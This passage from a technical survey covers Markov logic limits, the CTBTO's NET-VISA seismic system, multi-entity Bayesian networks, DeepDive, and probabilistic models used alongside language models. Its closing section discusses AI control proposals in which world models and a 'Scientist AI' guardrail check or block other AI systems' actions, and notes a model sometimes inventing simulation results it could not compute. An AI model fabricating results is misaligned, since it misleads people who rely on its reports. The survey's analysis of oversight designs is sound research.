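For many directed languages, the probabilities of first-order statements approach limits as the domain grows. *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (2021), also by Weitkämper, proves this for probabilistic logic programs and shows how to compute the limits. Much less was known about Markov logic until 2025 and 2026, when a series of papers found several kinds of behaviour.

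Koponen considers models with a single property, such as smoking, and formulas without quantifiers. As the population grows, the share of smokers settles near one of finitely many values. If some formulas with positive weight have more than one variable, these values are the points between 0 and 1 where a polynomial determined by the formulas and weights is largest.

In one example, the rule is that any two people have the same smoking habits, with weight ln 2, or about 0.69. (Koponen uses powers of 2 instead of e, so the weight in the paper is 1.) The probability that everyone smokes or nobody does is 0.93 for four people and 0.98 for five. As the population grows, the probability that everyone smokes and the probability that nobody does each approach 1/2. Anna's probability of smoking is 1/2 at every population size, but the probability that she and Bob match rises from 0.80 with two people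 to 0.99 with five. Checking only the probabilities for single people would miss this change. No directed model with smoking as its only predicate can approximate this limit, because it would have to make people's habits independent.

Weights can still influence the probabilities in large domains. In another example, each pair with one smoker and one non-smoker adds 2 ln 2 to a world's total weight, and each pair of non-smokers adds ln 2. As the number of people grows, the share of smokers approaches one third. With six people, the probability that exactly two smoke is 0.82. Different weights would lead to a different share.

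A third result concerns a rule that nobody has more than a fixed number of friends. A large enough weight makes it almost certain that everyone in a given population obeys the rule, but for any fixed weight, that probability goes to zero as the population grows. Koponen's proof starts with a world where everyone obeys the rule and gives one person too many friends. This lowers the world's probability by at most a constant factor, but there are n people to choose from. In a large enough population, the worlds with a violation therefore have nearly all the probability.

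*Exponential random graph models with soft clique constraints* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) studies a rule that penalizes any three people who are all friends with each other. For any positive weight, a large population almost certainly divides into two groups of nearly equal size. About half of the possible friendships between the groups exist, and almost none within them. The probability that two given people are friends therefore approaches 1/4. With a weight of 0.1 and only three people, the probability is 0.47. The weight does not affect the limit because the number of possible threesomes grows much faster than the number of possible friendships, so even a small penalty eventually dominates.

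Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, add a relation, such as friendship, to a single property. Their formulas have two variables and no quantifiers. They knew of no earlier proof, for any Markov logic network, that the probabilities of all first-order statements converge, or that some do not. They found three cases, and small changes in the weights can turn one into another. The following examples, with their weights made concrete, ignore friendship and give a weight to each kind of pair:

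| Two smokers | Two non-smokers | One of each | Very large population | Probabilities of first-order statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Everyone smokes | All approach 0 or 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Everyone smokes or nobody does, with probability 1/2 each | All approach 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | All but about 5 ln n people smoke | Some never settle |

In the last case, there are about 35 non-smokers among 1,000 people and about 69 among a million. The statement whose probability never converges is an elaborate one that encodes arithmetic. Simple queries can still converge. For example, Anna's probability of smoking approaches 1. Which case applies depends on where a polynomial of degree at most two reaches its maximum on the interval from 0 to 1. If the maximum is only at 0 or only at 1, it also depends on whether the slope there is zero, as it is in the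 last case but not in the first.

Dividing all the weights by n removes the differences between the three cases. The probability of every first-order statement then approaches 0 or 1 as n grows, and the weights do not affect the limit. The theorem does not cover the share of people who smoke, which first-order logic cannot express.

### When to move a model to a larger domain

A projective model can be applied to a different number of objects if its training data were a random sample and it doesn't reuse parameters. For other models, it helps to ask whether an effect depends on the number or the proportion of its causes. If one call is enough to trigger a warning, a noisy-or with the original parameters is appropriate. If people follow the majority of their friends, an average or a scaled directed model is better. Weitkämper particularly recommends scaling for a model trained on a random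 sample of the full data.

Markov logic is safest when the links are known and the new objects have no links to those in the query, as when Anna had nine neighbours who were not her friends. Some conditional probabilities also stay the same when the population changes. In Tousinejad and Koponen's models with one property and one relation, the probability that two people are friends, given whether each of them smokes, is the same in every population. Such a model could therefore be used to predict friendships between people whose smoking habits are known, even if its predictions about how many people smoke are useless.

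If many links are unknown, the modeller should retrain the model on data of about the intended size, or learn from domains of several sizes how the weights should change. Koponen's result about friendships shows that a large weight may not be enough to preserve a rule that had no exceptions in a small training set. If exceptions really are impossible, the modeller should make the rule a hard constraint.

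A simple test is to add objects without entering any evidence about them, then repeat the query. In the epidemic model, adding a second person raises the probability from 0.65 to 0.78. If the modeller can't explain such a change by something in the subject being modelled, the model is not ready for a larger domain. The test should include joint queries, such as whether Anna and Bob both smoke. It should also use domain sizes as close as possible to the intended one, since a model can pass with 20 objects and fail with 20,000.

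## Which working systems have used these models, and with what results?

The best-documented working system searches for nuclear tests. Many other applications remained prototypes, and their developers often tested them only on simulated data.

### Listening for nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It has not yet entered into force, but the organization preparing for it in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some stations record ground vibrations, some detect sound in the ocean or air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases.

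Almost all the events that seismic stations record are earthquakes. The software has to work out how many events there were, and when and where each one happened. Nobody can list these events in advance, so the problem suits an open-universe model.

Each seismic station compares the average strength of its signal over a short period with the average over a longer one. If the ratio is high enough, the station reports an "arrival", with its time, strength and direction. A central program then determines which arrivals from different stations came from the same event. This is difficult because there are many thousands of arrivals a day, and up to 90% of them are false.

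Since the early 2000s, the CTBTO has used a program called Global Association, which groups arrivals with hand-written rules. Arora, Russell and Sudderth reported in *NET-VISA* (2013) that it missed nearly a third of the events that mattered and that about half of the events it listed were spurious. A large team of analysts corrects its list by hand.

### A model of events and noise

NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis) replaces the rules with a probability model of how events produce arrivals. The original version has four parts:

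- **Events.** The number of events follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 4.6 an hour. Most are likely to be near past earthquakes, but one part in a thousand of the probability is spread evenly over the Earth, because an explosion could happen anywhere. Each step up in magnitude makes an event ten times rarer.
- **True arrivals.** An event sends out 14 kinds of seismic wave, and each kind can cause at most one arrival at each station. The chance of an arrival depends on the event's magnitude and depth and its distance from the station.
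- **False arrivals.** Each station also reports noise, at its own rate.
- **Coda arrivals.** The tail of a signal can trigger further spurious arrivals, which tend to resemble the one before them.

NET-VISA tests whether a supposed event is real by comparing the explanation that the event caused the arrivals with the explanation that there was no event and the arrivals are noise.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds of an event at a certain place and time start at 1 to 10,000. Three stations report arrivals that are each 200 times as probable if the event happened, which raises the odds to 800 to 1 in its favour. But two other stations, each with an 80% chance of detecting the event, recorded nothing. Each silence multiplies the odds by 0.2, reducing them to 32 to 1. With five silent stations instead of two, the odds would be about 4 to 1 against the event. Older methods locate an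 event using only the arrivals assigned to it, so they don't use the evidence from silent stations.

NET-VISA searches for the best set of events with a method specific to this problem. The direction and angle of a single arrival give a rough guess at its source, and NET-VISA builds candidate events around such guesses. It then repeatedly reassigns arrivals, adjusts each event's location, time and magnitude, and deletes events with too little support. Arora and colleagues found this faster and more accurate than simple Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. The drawback is that the program returns only the most probable set of events it finds, without probabilities for the alternatives.

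Even so, the search required a lot of computation. Processing one week of data took about four and a half days on a single processor core. Keeping up with the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan took a machine with 160 cores.

### How many events does it miss?

Arora and colleagues tested both programs on a week of data that they had not used for training. They treated the analysts' corrected list as the truth:

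| Magnitude | Events | Found by the old program | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| **All** | **832** | **69.7%** | **88.5%** |

NET-VISA missed about 96 events, compared with about 252 for the old program, and did not report more false events. The improvement was greatest where evidence was scarce. Both programs found every event that had stations on all sides. When the stations that detected an event all lay in roughly the same direction from it, the old program found 49% and NET-VISA 77%.

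NET-VISA had a slight advantage in the comparison because the old program does not let the network's auxiliary stations start a new event. But analysts begin with the old program's list, so their corrected version may favour that program.

Regional earthquake catalogues provide a more independent check because they use many more stations. One such catalogue listed 132 events in the continental United States during the test period. The CTBTO's analysts found four of them, and NET-VISA found 19. All of the analysts' events in that region had a match in the catalogue, but about one in ten of NET-VISA's did not.

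Longer tests gave similar results. Russell reports that of 27,294 events between magnitude 3 and 4 in 2009, the old program missed 27.4% and NET-VISA missed 11.1%. *Fine-Scale Event Location and Error Analysis in NET-VISA* reports that in evaluations since 2012, NET-VISA has missed roughly 60% fewer events than the old program every year.

The gain in the final bulletin is smaller, because analysts already find many of the events that the old program misses. In a trial on three days of data, NET-VISA proposed 116 events that were not on the analysts' corrected list. The analysts accepted 42 of them, but only six were detected widely enough to qualify for the official bulletin.

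### Explosions in unexpected places

North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 suggests that NET-VISA can detect a large explosion in a quiet region, even though the model assigns a higher probability to events near past earthquakes. The event scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and its unusual location lowered that score by only 12.7. Russell reports that NET-VISA's estimate of the location was 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance.

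The assumption about location matters more for weak events. Arora and colleagues describe one north of New Zealand that had matching arrivals at only three stations and a total score of 16. NET-VISA placed it in an area with more past earthquakes, about two degrees from the analysts' location, while the old program was about eight degrees off. The assumption may well have helped here, but it could pull the estimate in the wrong direction for a small explosion far from any known earthquake.

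### From prototype to daily use

The project began in 2009. In July 2017, NET-VISA started producing its own list of events alongside the old program's, and since January 2018 all the analysts have used it to look for events missing from the old list. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86.4% of the events in the official bulletin, compared with 69.8% for the old program.

Replacing the old program took much longer. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) still reported tests of a version set up like the full operational system. One remaining question was how often to retrain the model. The version in use had relearned many of its probabilities every week from the previous 60 days of data. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and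 colleagues, 2025) describes learning them instead from five to ten years of data and keeping them for a year or more, which should make the results more consistent.

In 2025, the CTBTO's working group on verification agreed that analysts should start from the list that NET-VISA produces with these long-term probabilities. The CTBTO describes this as an approval and does not say that the switch is complete.

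The software is still maintained. Poplavskiy, Perez and colleagues list version 2.5.15, which has an improved training script, among the tools in a package the CTBTO released for national data centres in February 2025.

### Multi-entity networks for ships, fraud and robots

Multi-entity Bayesian networks have a wider range of applications but much weaker evidence of results. Two tools made many of these applications possible. PR-OWL extends OWL, the standard web language for ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of thing in a subject and how they are related, and with PR-OWL it can also contain MFrags. UnBBayes, an open-source program from the University of Brasília, lets a modeller draw MFrags on screen, enter findings and build a situation-specific Bayesian network.

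Most of the applications concern situation awareness, which means working out what is happening from many incomplete reports and predicting what will happen next. The military system that grouped vehicle reports into units was an early example. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (Park and Laskey, 2018) lists nine publications on such systems from 2000 to 2017. It also cites a 2016 review which found that multi-entity networks covered the features of complex situations more fully than the alternatives. This finding concerns what the language can express and doesn't show that the systems predict well.

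Park and Laskey illustrate the approach with a small model for guarding a critical site. An approaching object is fast or slow, and its speed depends on its speed the moment before. The threat to the site is high or low, depending on the object's speed. A real model needs many more MFrags, and they say that building one for a new application is still challenging. Because these models tend to share elements such as targets, sensors, locations and times, Park and Laskey propose a standard set of parts to start from. Their two use cases are monitoring ships and running a factory.

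PROGNOS, a research project on naval operations at George Mason University, used PR-OWL to combine reports about a ship's behaviour, crew and connections and judge whether it was a threat. The researchers used a simulator to generate ships and reports for testing. Simulation provides a correct answer for every case, which real surveillance data rarely do. But if the simulator and the model share assumptions about how suspicious ships behave, a good score is weak evidence that the model would work on real ships.

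In Brazil, researchers worked with a fraud specialist from the Office of the Comptroller General, the federal government's audit agency, on a PR-OWL model of fraud in public procurement. One sign of fraud is a company that wins large contracts although its registered owner has little income or education, since the owner may be a front for somebody else. Another is a personal connection between bidders that are supposed to be competing. The model can combine evidence of these signs from different databases. The published tests used constructed cases, so they do not show how many real frauds the model would catch or how many honest companies it would flag.

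A European project on cooperating underwater robots combined an ontology and logical rules, which handled what was certain, with a multi-entity Bayesian network, which handled unreliable readings. In 2017, the project's researchers published a case study on monitoring an oil spill, with results from simulation.

### Turning text into databases

DeepDive, developed by Christopher Ré's group at Stanford University, extracted facts from large collections of text. It grew out of the same line of research as Tuffy, the database system for Markov logic. Building a database of married couples, for example, involves these steps:

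1. Find every sentence that mentions two people, and treat each pair as a candidate.
2. Describe each sentence by its features, such as the words "and his wife" between the two names.
3. Label some candidates automatically. If an existing database says that two people are married, sentences mentioning both count as positive examples, even though some of them will be about something else.
4. Add rules that connect candidates, for instance that marriage is mutual.
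5. Ground the rules into a network of weighted factors, learn the weights, and use Gibbs sampling to estimate the probability of each candidate fact.

The user then keeps the facts whose probability is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives better precision but leaves out more true facts. If the probabilities are accurate, about nine out of ten facts with a probability of 0.9 will be correct, and the user can check this by reading a sample of those facts.

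The best-known scientific application, PaleoDeepDive, built a database of information about fossils by extracting it from research papers. Its developers compared this database with one that palaeontologists had compiled by hand over many years. They reported in 2014 that the system performed about as well as human readers on several complex extraction tasks, and that the two databases showed similar changes in the diversity of life over time.

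DeepDive is no longer under active development. Its researchers founded a company, Lattice Data, which Apple bought in 2017, and the Stanford group moved on to Snorkel. Like DeepDive, Snorkel labels examples automatically with imperfect rules, but it uses the labels to train an ordinary machine learning model instead of a network of connected facts.

The most reliable figures for Markov logic on entity resolution still come from the citation collections described earlier. The high precision on Cora is encouraging, but a company with millions of customer records has far more possible pairs, and almost none of them match. Even a very low rate of false matches per pair could then produce more false matches than true ones.

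### What the successful systems share

NET-VISA and DeepDive both dealt with a shortage of labelled examples. Since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and they have run far too few tests to train a program to recognize them directly. But waves from explosions and earthquakes travel through the same rock, so NET-VISA can learn from earthquakes how the waves travel. Two and a half months of the analysts' records were enough to train the version tested in 2013. Some stations had recorded very few waves of certain kinds, so the model based its estimates for those stations partly on data from the others. DeepDive used existing databases instead of hand-labelled sentences.

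The systems also relied heavily on expert knowledge. NET-VISA uses standard tables of seismic wave travel times and a well-established law for how often earthquakes of each size occur. Arora and colleagues expected its accuracy to depend mainly on how well the model described such facts. The Brazilian fraud model similarly relied on a specialist's knowledge, but nobody could measure how good that knowledge was without real cases to test the model on.

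NET-VISA is fast because it uses a search designed for seismic data, and the citation-matching program similarly relied on its own rules for splits and mergers. DeepDive was closer to a general tool, since its users wrote only rules and features. This was possible because step 1 produced a fixed list of candidate facts, so the sampler never had to create or delete objects.

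## What do these logics add to AI systems built on language models?

NET-VISA and the Brazilian fraud model depended on subject experts. Large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, have learned much of that knowledge and can answer questions on almost any subject without a hand-written model. An explicit probability model can still add a lasting record of beliefs that people can inspect and that stays consistent across questions.

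### What an explicit model offers

If a starship model overestimates the danger from Romulans, a modeller can find the rule responsible and change one number. *BayesL* (2025) describes a query language for inspecting Bayesian networks. A user can ask whether changing one entry in the table for grades would raise the probability of a strong reference letter above 0.7. A language model has no such entry to change, because its knowledge is spread across billions of parameters.

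An explicit model also keeps beliefs consistent, since every answer comes from the same distribution. Suppose someone gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. They should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the first happens, and $0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. If they buy both, they pay $1.10 and get back $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

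In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three language models' answers to 30 groups of forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the groups contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked related questions in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could mostly apply the rules, but they had no shared set of probabilities to keep their answers consistent across chats.

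Finally, a probability model can treat an unrecorded fact as unknown instead of false. But a single probability doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence on both sides, as shown by the example of Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes GK, a theorem prover that separates these cases by giving four numbers: support for a statement, support against it, conflict and ignorance.

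Suppose one source claims with confidence 0.5 that an animal is a bird, another claims with confidence 0.5 that it is not, and birds fly with confidence 0.9. If ProbLog treats the two claims as separate facts, it gives "the animal flies" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. GK cancels the opposing claims before it applies the rule. It reports complete ignorance, with no support in either direction, and identifies the disputed fact. The drawback is that GK's numbers measure support from the available proofs, not the probability that a statement is true.

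### Reasoning without an explicit model

Some language models have become good at recognizing what they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026, measures a model's "hallucination rate", which is how often it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part, when it doesn't give a correct one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

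If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a rate of 4% means wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions, and a rate of 11% means wrong answers to 4.4%. However, a model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often, and Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on the test's combined score for knowledge and reliability.

The test doesn't measure calibration. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated about the next word and still give a high probability to a false statement. This can happen with a popular misconception, which is a likely continuation of many sentences. Training a model to give answers that people prefer can also make it overconfident.

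Language models can now do much of the belief updating too. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The models received all the relevant probabilities and had to work out which class a protein belonged to. Without step-by-step reasoning, their final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian program. Gemma 4 31B matched the program when it reasoned step by step.

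In a harder version, the probabilities had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that this required a simulation, but it sometimes made up the results when it couldn't run code. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program.

This result weakens the case for special software to carry out every update for a language model. It is weaker evidence against explicit models, because the successful system wrote and ran one. The researchers had also supplied the correct probabilities, and finding those is usually the hard part. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs so that they stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

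Hand-built models take a lot of expert work, and their probabilities don't show whether their assumptions are right. Suppose the odds that a ship is hostile start at 1 to 100, and three reports arrive that are each ten times as probable if the ship is hostile as if it isn't. A model that treats the reports as independent gives a probability of 0.91 that the ship is hostile. If two of the reports were copied from the third, the correct probability is 0.09. The citation model that split up copies of the same error also failed because it treated copies as independent.

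### A new program for each situation

One way to avoid building a model by hand is to have a language model write it. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, used Llama 3.1 70B to write a probabilistic program for each of a series of stories about sport. Such a program makes random choices, such as an athlete's strength, so each run generates a possible world. The method has four steps:

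1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code, which may refer to functions that don't exist yet.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which.
3. It writes a program that defines the missing functions.
4. A solver runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and works out the answers from the rest.

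In the first two steps, the language model produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the best.

A situation-specific Bayesian network is also a small model built for one query, but a person writes its fragments, which all belong to a single joint distribution. Wong and colleagues' method needs no library of fragments. In one experiment, volunteers added details to the stories, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink. The language model added a variable for the drink and multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. The drawback is that the language model writes each program from scratch. One program may make effort depend on strength while the next treats them as independent, so answers are guaranteed to be consistent only within a single program.

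The programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in words first. The difference was largest for the stories with added details, while on the biathlon the methods did about equally well. Wong and colleagues found that the language model's answers often changed too much after a single surprising result. Suppose the faster of two runners wins 80% of their races and we don't know at first which one is faster. After three wins for Kai, the probability that Kai is faster is 98%. One loss should lower it only to 94%, but the language model's answer sometimes switched to the other runner after such a loss.

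This experiment measured agreement with people, not accuracy. Some of the programs were also wrong. A few didn't use the team's average speed where the description called for it. Many failed to represent an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers supplied functions for the order of events. A solver can't correct such errors because it works only from the program. Stronger language models would probably write better programs, but they would also give better direct answers.

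### Networks built by a language model

Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, had a language model build a Bayesian network instead. It lists factors that could affect an outcome, groups them by theme, picks out those that apply to the case, and estimates how strongly each one favours the outcome. In the main test, the system had to judge which of two extra details supported an outcome more strongly, or whether they supported it equally. The scores below compare these judgments with people's, and a perfect score is 1. All the methods except random guessing used the language model Qwen2.5-72B:

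| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| Ask for a probability | 0.470 |
| BIRD, an earlier method that also lists factors | 0.526 |
| Ask which detail gives more support | 0.534 |
| ANCHOR | 0.606 |

On six other tasks, ANCHOR with Qwen2.5-72B was compared with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, working without a Bayesian network. DeepSeek-V3 did better on two of them, including a set of everyday planning problems, where it was right 85.0% of the time and ANCHOR 76.4%. A better language model may therefore help more than a network on some tasks.

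Listing more factors can also make the answer less accurate. If one factor favours an outcome with probability 0.8 and the outcomes start out equally probable, the answer is 0.80. If the language model lists the same factor twice in different words and the network treats the two as independent, the answer becomes 0.94. ANCHOR reduces this problem by connecting related factors to a shared hidden variable. Qiu and colleagues still warn that a language model can invent connections, and recommend human oversight.

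Where data are available, they can correct some of these mistakes. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that prompts a language model once for a whole graph, then improves the graph using scores computed from data. On ten standard networks, it outperformed methods that used only a language model or only data. But these networks are widely published, so some of them may have been in the language model's training data.

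### Programs as training data

Training on the output of probabilistic programs can also improve a language model, even if the model never runs such a program itself. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) generated more than 10,000 scenarios, each with its own program. They ran the programs and trained small language models to reproduce the resulting distributions.

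On new sports stories, Llama 3 8B's average answers correlated more strongly with people's after training. The R² between them, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, rose from 0.509 to 0.775. Wong and colleagues' programs scored 0.769, so the small model had learned to match people's judgments about as well as the programs did, without writing any code.

Training improved calibration on other subjects too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.281 to 0.112. Rescaling the original model's confidence reduced the gap slightly more, to 0.100, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.069.

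Zhang and colleagues point out that the training data are only as good as the programs, which a language model wrote. The trained model also lacks the main benefit of an explicit model, because its answers come without a program that anyone can check.

### Neural networks that supply probabilities

In DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, people write the rules of a probabilistic logic program and a neural network supplies the probabilities of some of its facts. The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network thinks the first image is a 3 with probability 0.9 or an 8 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 5 with probability 0.7 or a 0 with probability 0.3. Two combinations add up to 8, so

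P(sum is 8) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

If the training data give the sum as 8, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of that sum. The network can learn to read digits this way from examples labelled only with their sums. In Manhaeve and colleagues' experiments, this method needed fewer examples than training an ordinary network to predict the sum directly, because the rules already contained addition.

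Inference takes the most computation, because finding a query's probability from many uncertain facts is a #P-hard counting problem. *DPNL* (2026) describes an algorithm that assigns truth values to the facts one at a time and uses logic to detect when the remaining facts can't change the answer. For example, if the query is whether two digits sum to 8 and the first digit is a 9, the algorithm can ignore the second.

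*DeepProofLog* (2025) avoids the counting problem by using a distribution over proofs instead of possible worlds. A neural network defines this distribution by choosing each step of a proof. This can make the search faster, but the result no longer has the simple meaning that a query's probability has in ProbLog.

Addition suits this approach unusually well because its rules are complete and have no exceptions. A neural network can identify a ship in a photograph, but someone still has to provide the rules about what the ship is likely to do.

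### Rules that check the answers

A more cautious design uses a separate program, rather than the language model, to work out what follows from the facts. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a system for exploring arguments about a case, the user describes a new fact or rule in English and the language model translates it into logic. The user sees the formal version before the system applies it. The separate program then works out which conclusions stand, and the language model explains them with quotations from the case documents.

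This prevents the language model from inventing a step in the argument, but the model can still mistranslate a rule, and catching that error depends on users who can read the formal version. The system also has no probabilities, so it can't compare the strength of two uncertain conclusions as a Bayesian network can.

Even when a system computes probabilities, the language model can distort them in its explanation. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine language models to choose verbal descriptions for another system's predictions. The descriptions did not accurately reflect the numbers, even when the models received a summary of each prediction's probability and uncertainty. A system that explains risks to people should therefore show the number next to the words.

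### World models for AI safety

Some proposals for controlling very capable AI systems rely on explicit models of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a framework with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
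- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead show that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, based on this approach.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighting each by its probability. The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, blocking another AI system's action if the probability of serious harm is too high.

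Suppose the limit is 1%. An action's risk is 0.1% under a theory with probability 0.9, and 20% under a rival theory with probability 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%, so the guardrail blocks the action even though its risk is below the limit under the more probable theory. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), studies a stricter approach that uses the highest risk under any plausible theory, which would be 20% here.

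Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Other researchers have built small systems that share some of its features. The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) learns games by keeping a probability distribution over possible sets of rules, each written as a program. It updates the distribution after each experience and can also learn from advice by estimating how likely someone would be to give it under each set of rules. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies Bayesian updating to theories written in English or code and uses them to choose informative questions. These papers test learning and don't show that such a model could restrain a capable AI system.

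Both proposals would need several things from a modelling language:

- **Unlisted objects.** An AI system connected to the internet can affect people and software that no modeller has listed. A closed-universe model would leave harm to them out of the total.
- **General statements.** A rule that no patient may receive two incompatible drugs must cover every patient and every pair of drugs.
- **Reliable upper limits on risk.** If an action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 simulated worlds will contain no disaster 99% of the time. Sampling alone therefore can't show that such a small risk is acceptable. Exact lifted inference could, but it is fast only for restricted kinds of rule.
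- **Stability.** A limit on risk would mean little if adding unobserved people could change it, as in the Markov logic model of an epidemic.

### Specification, scale and model error

Specifications are difficult to write because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. It is much easier to specify that a power grid must stay within its voltage limits than that an AI assistant must not manipulate anyone. One can start with narrow engineering problems, but that leaves out many of the dangers that motivate the proposals. Another option is to treat the meaning of a rule as uncertain and block an action if it would be harmful under any plausible interpretation. That would be safer, but it could block many useful actions.

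Scale is a problem because even the seismic model, which covers one kind of event, took years to develop. Supporters reply that a world model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the specification, and that AI systems can write most of the rest. Wong and colleagues' results make this more plausible than it was in 2015, although their programs covered short sports stories and still contained mistakes. People would also have to review the model, which they could do only in principle if it were a million lines long.

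Model error is the hardest of the three to answer. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a symbolic model and not to the world. If the model leaves out a way for an action to cause harm, the action can be dangerous even though the proof is flawless. Averaging over many theories helps only if at least one plausible theory includes the danger. If every theory treats the three copied reports about the ship as independent, averaging will not correct the resulting overconfidence.

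A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple, safe mode when the two differ. This works well for a power grid, where engineers can observe small deviations before a failure. It offers much less protection when the first visible effect of an action is a disaster.
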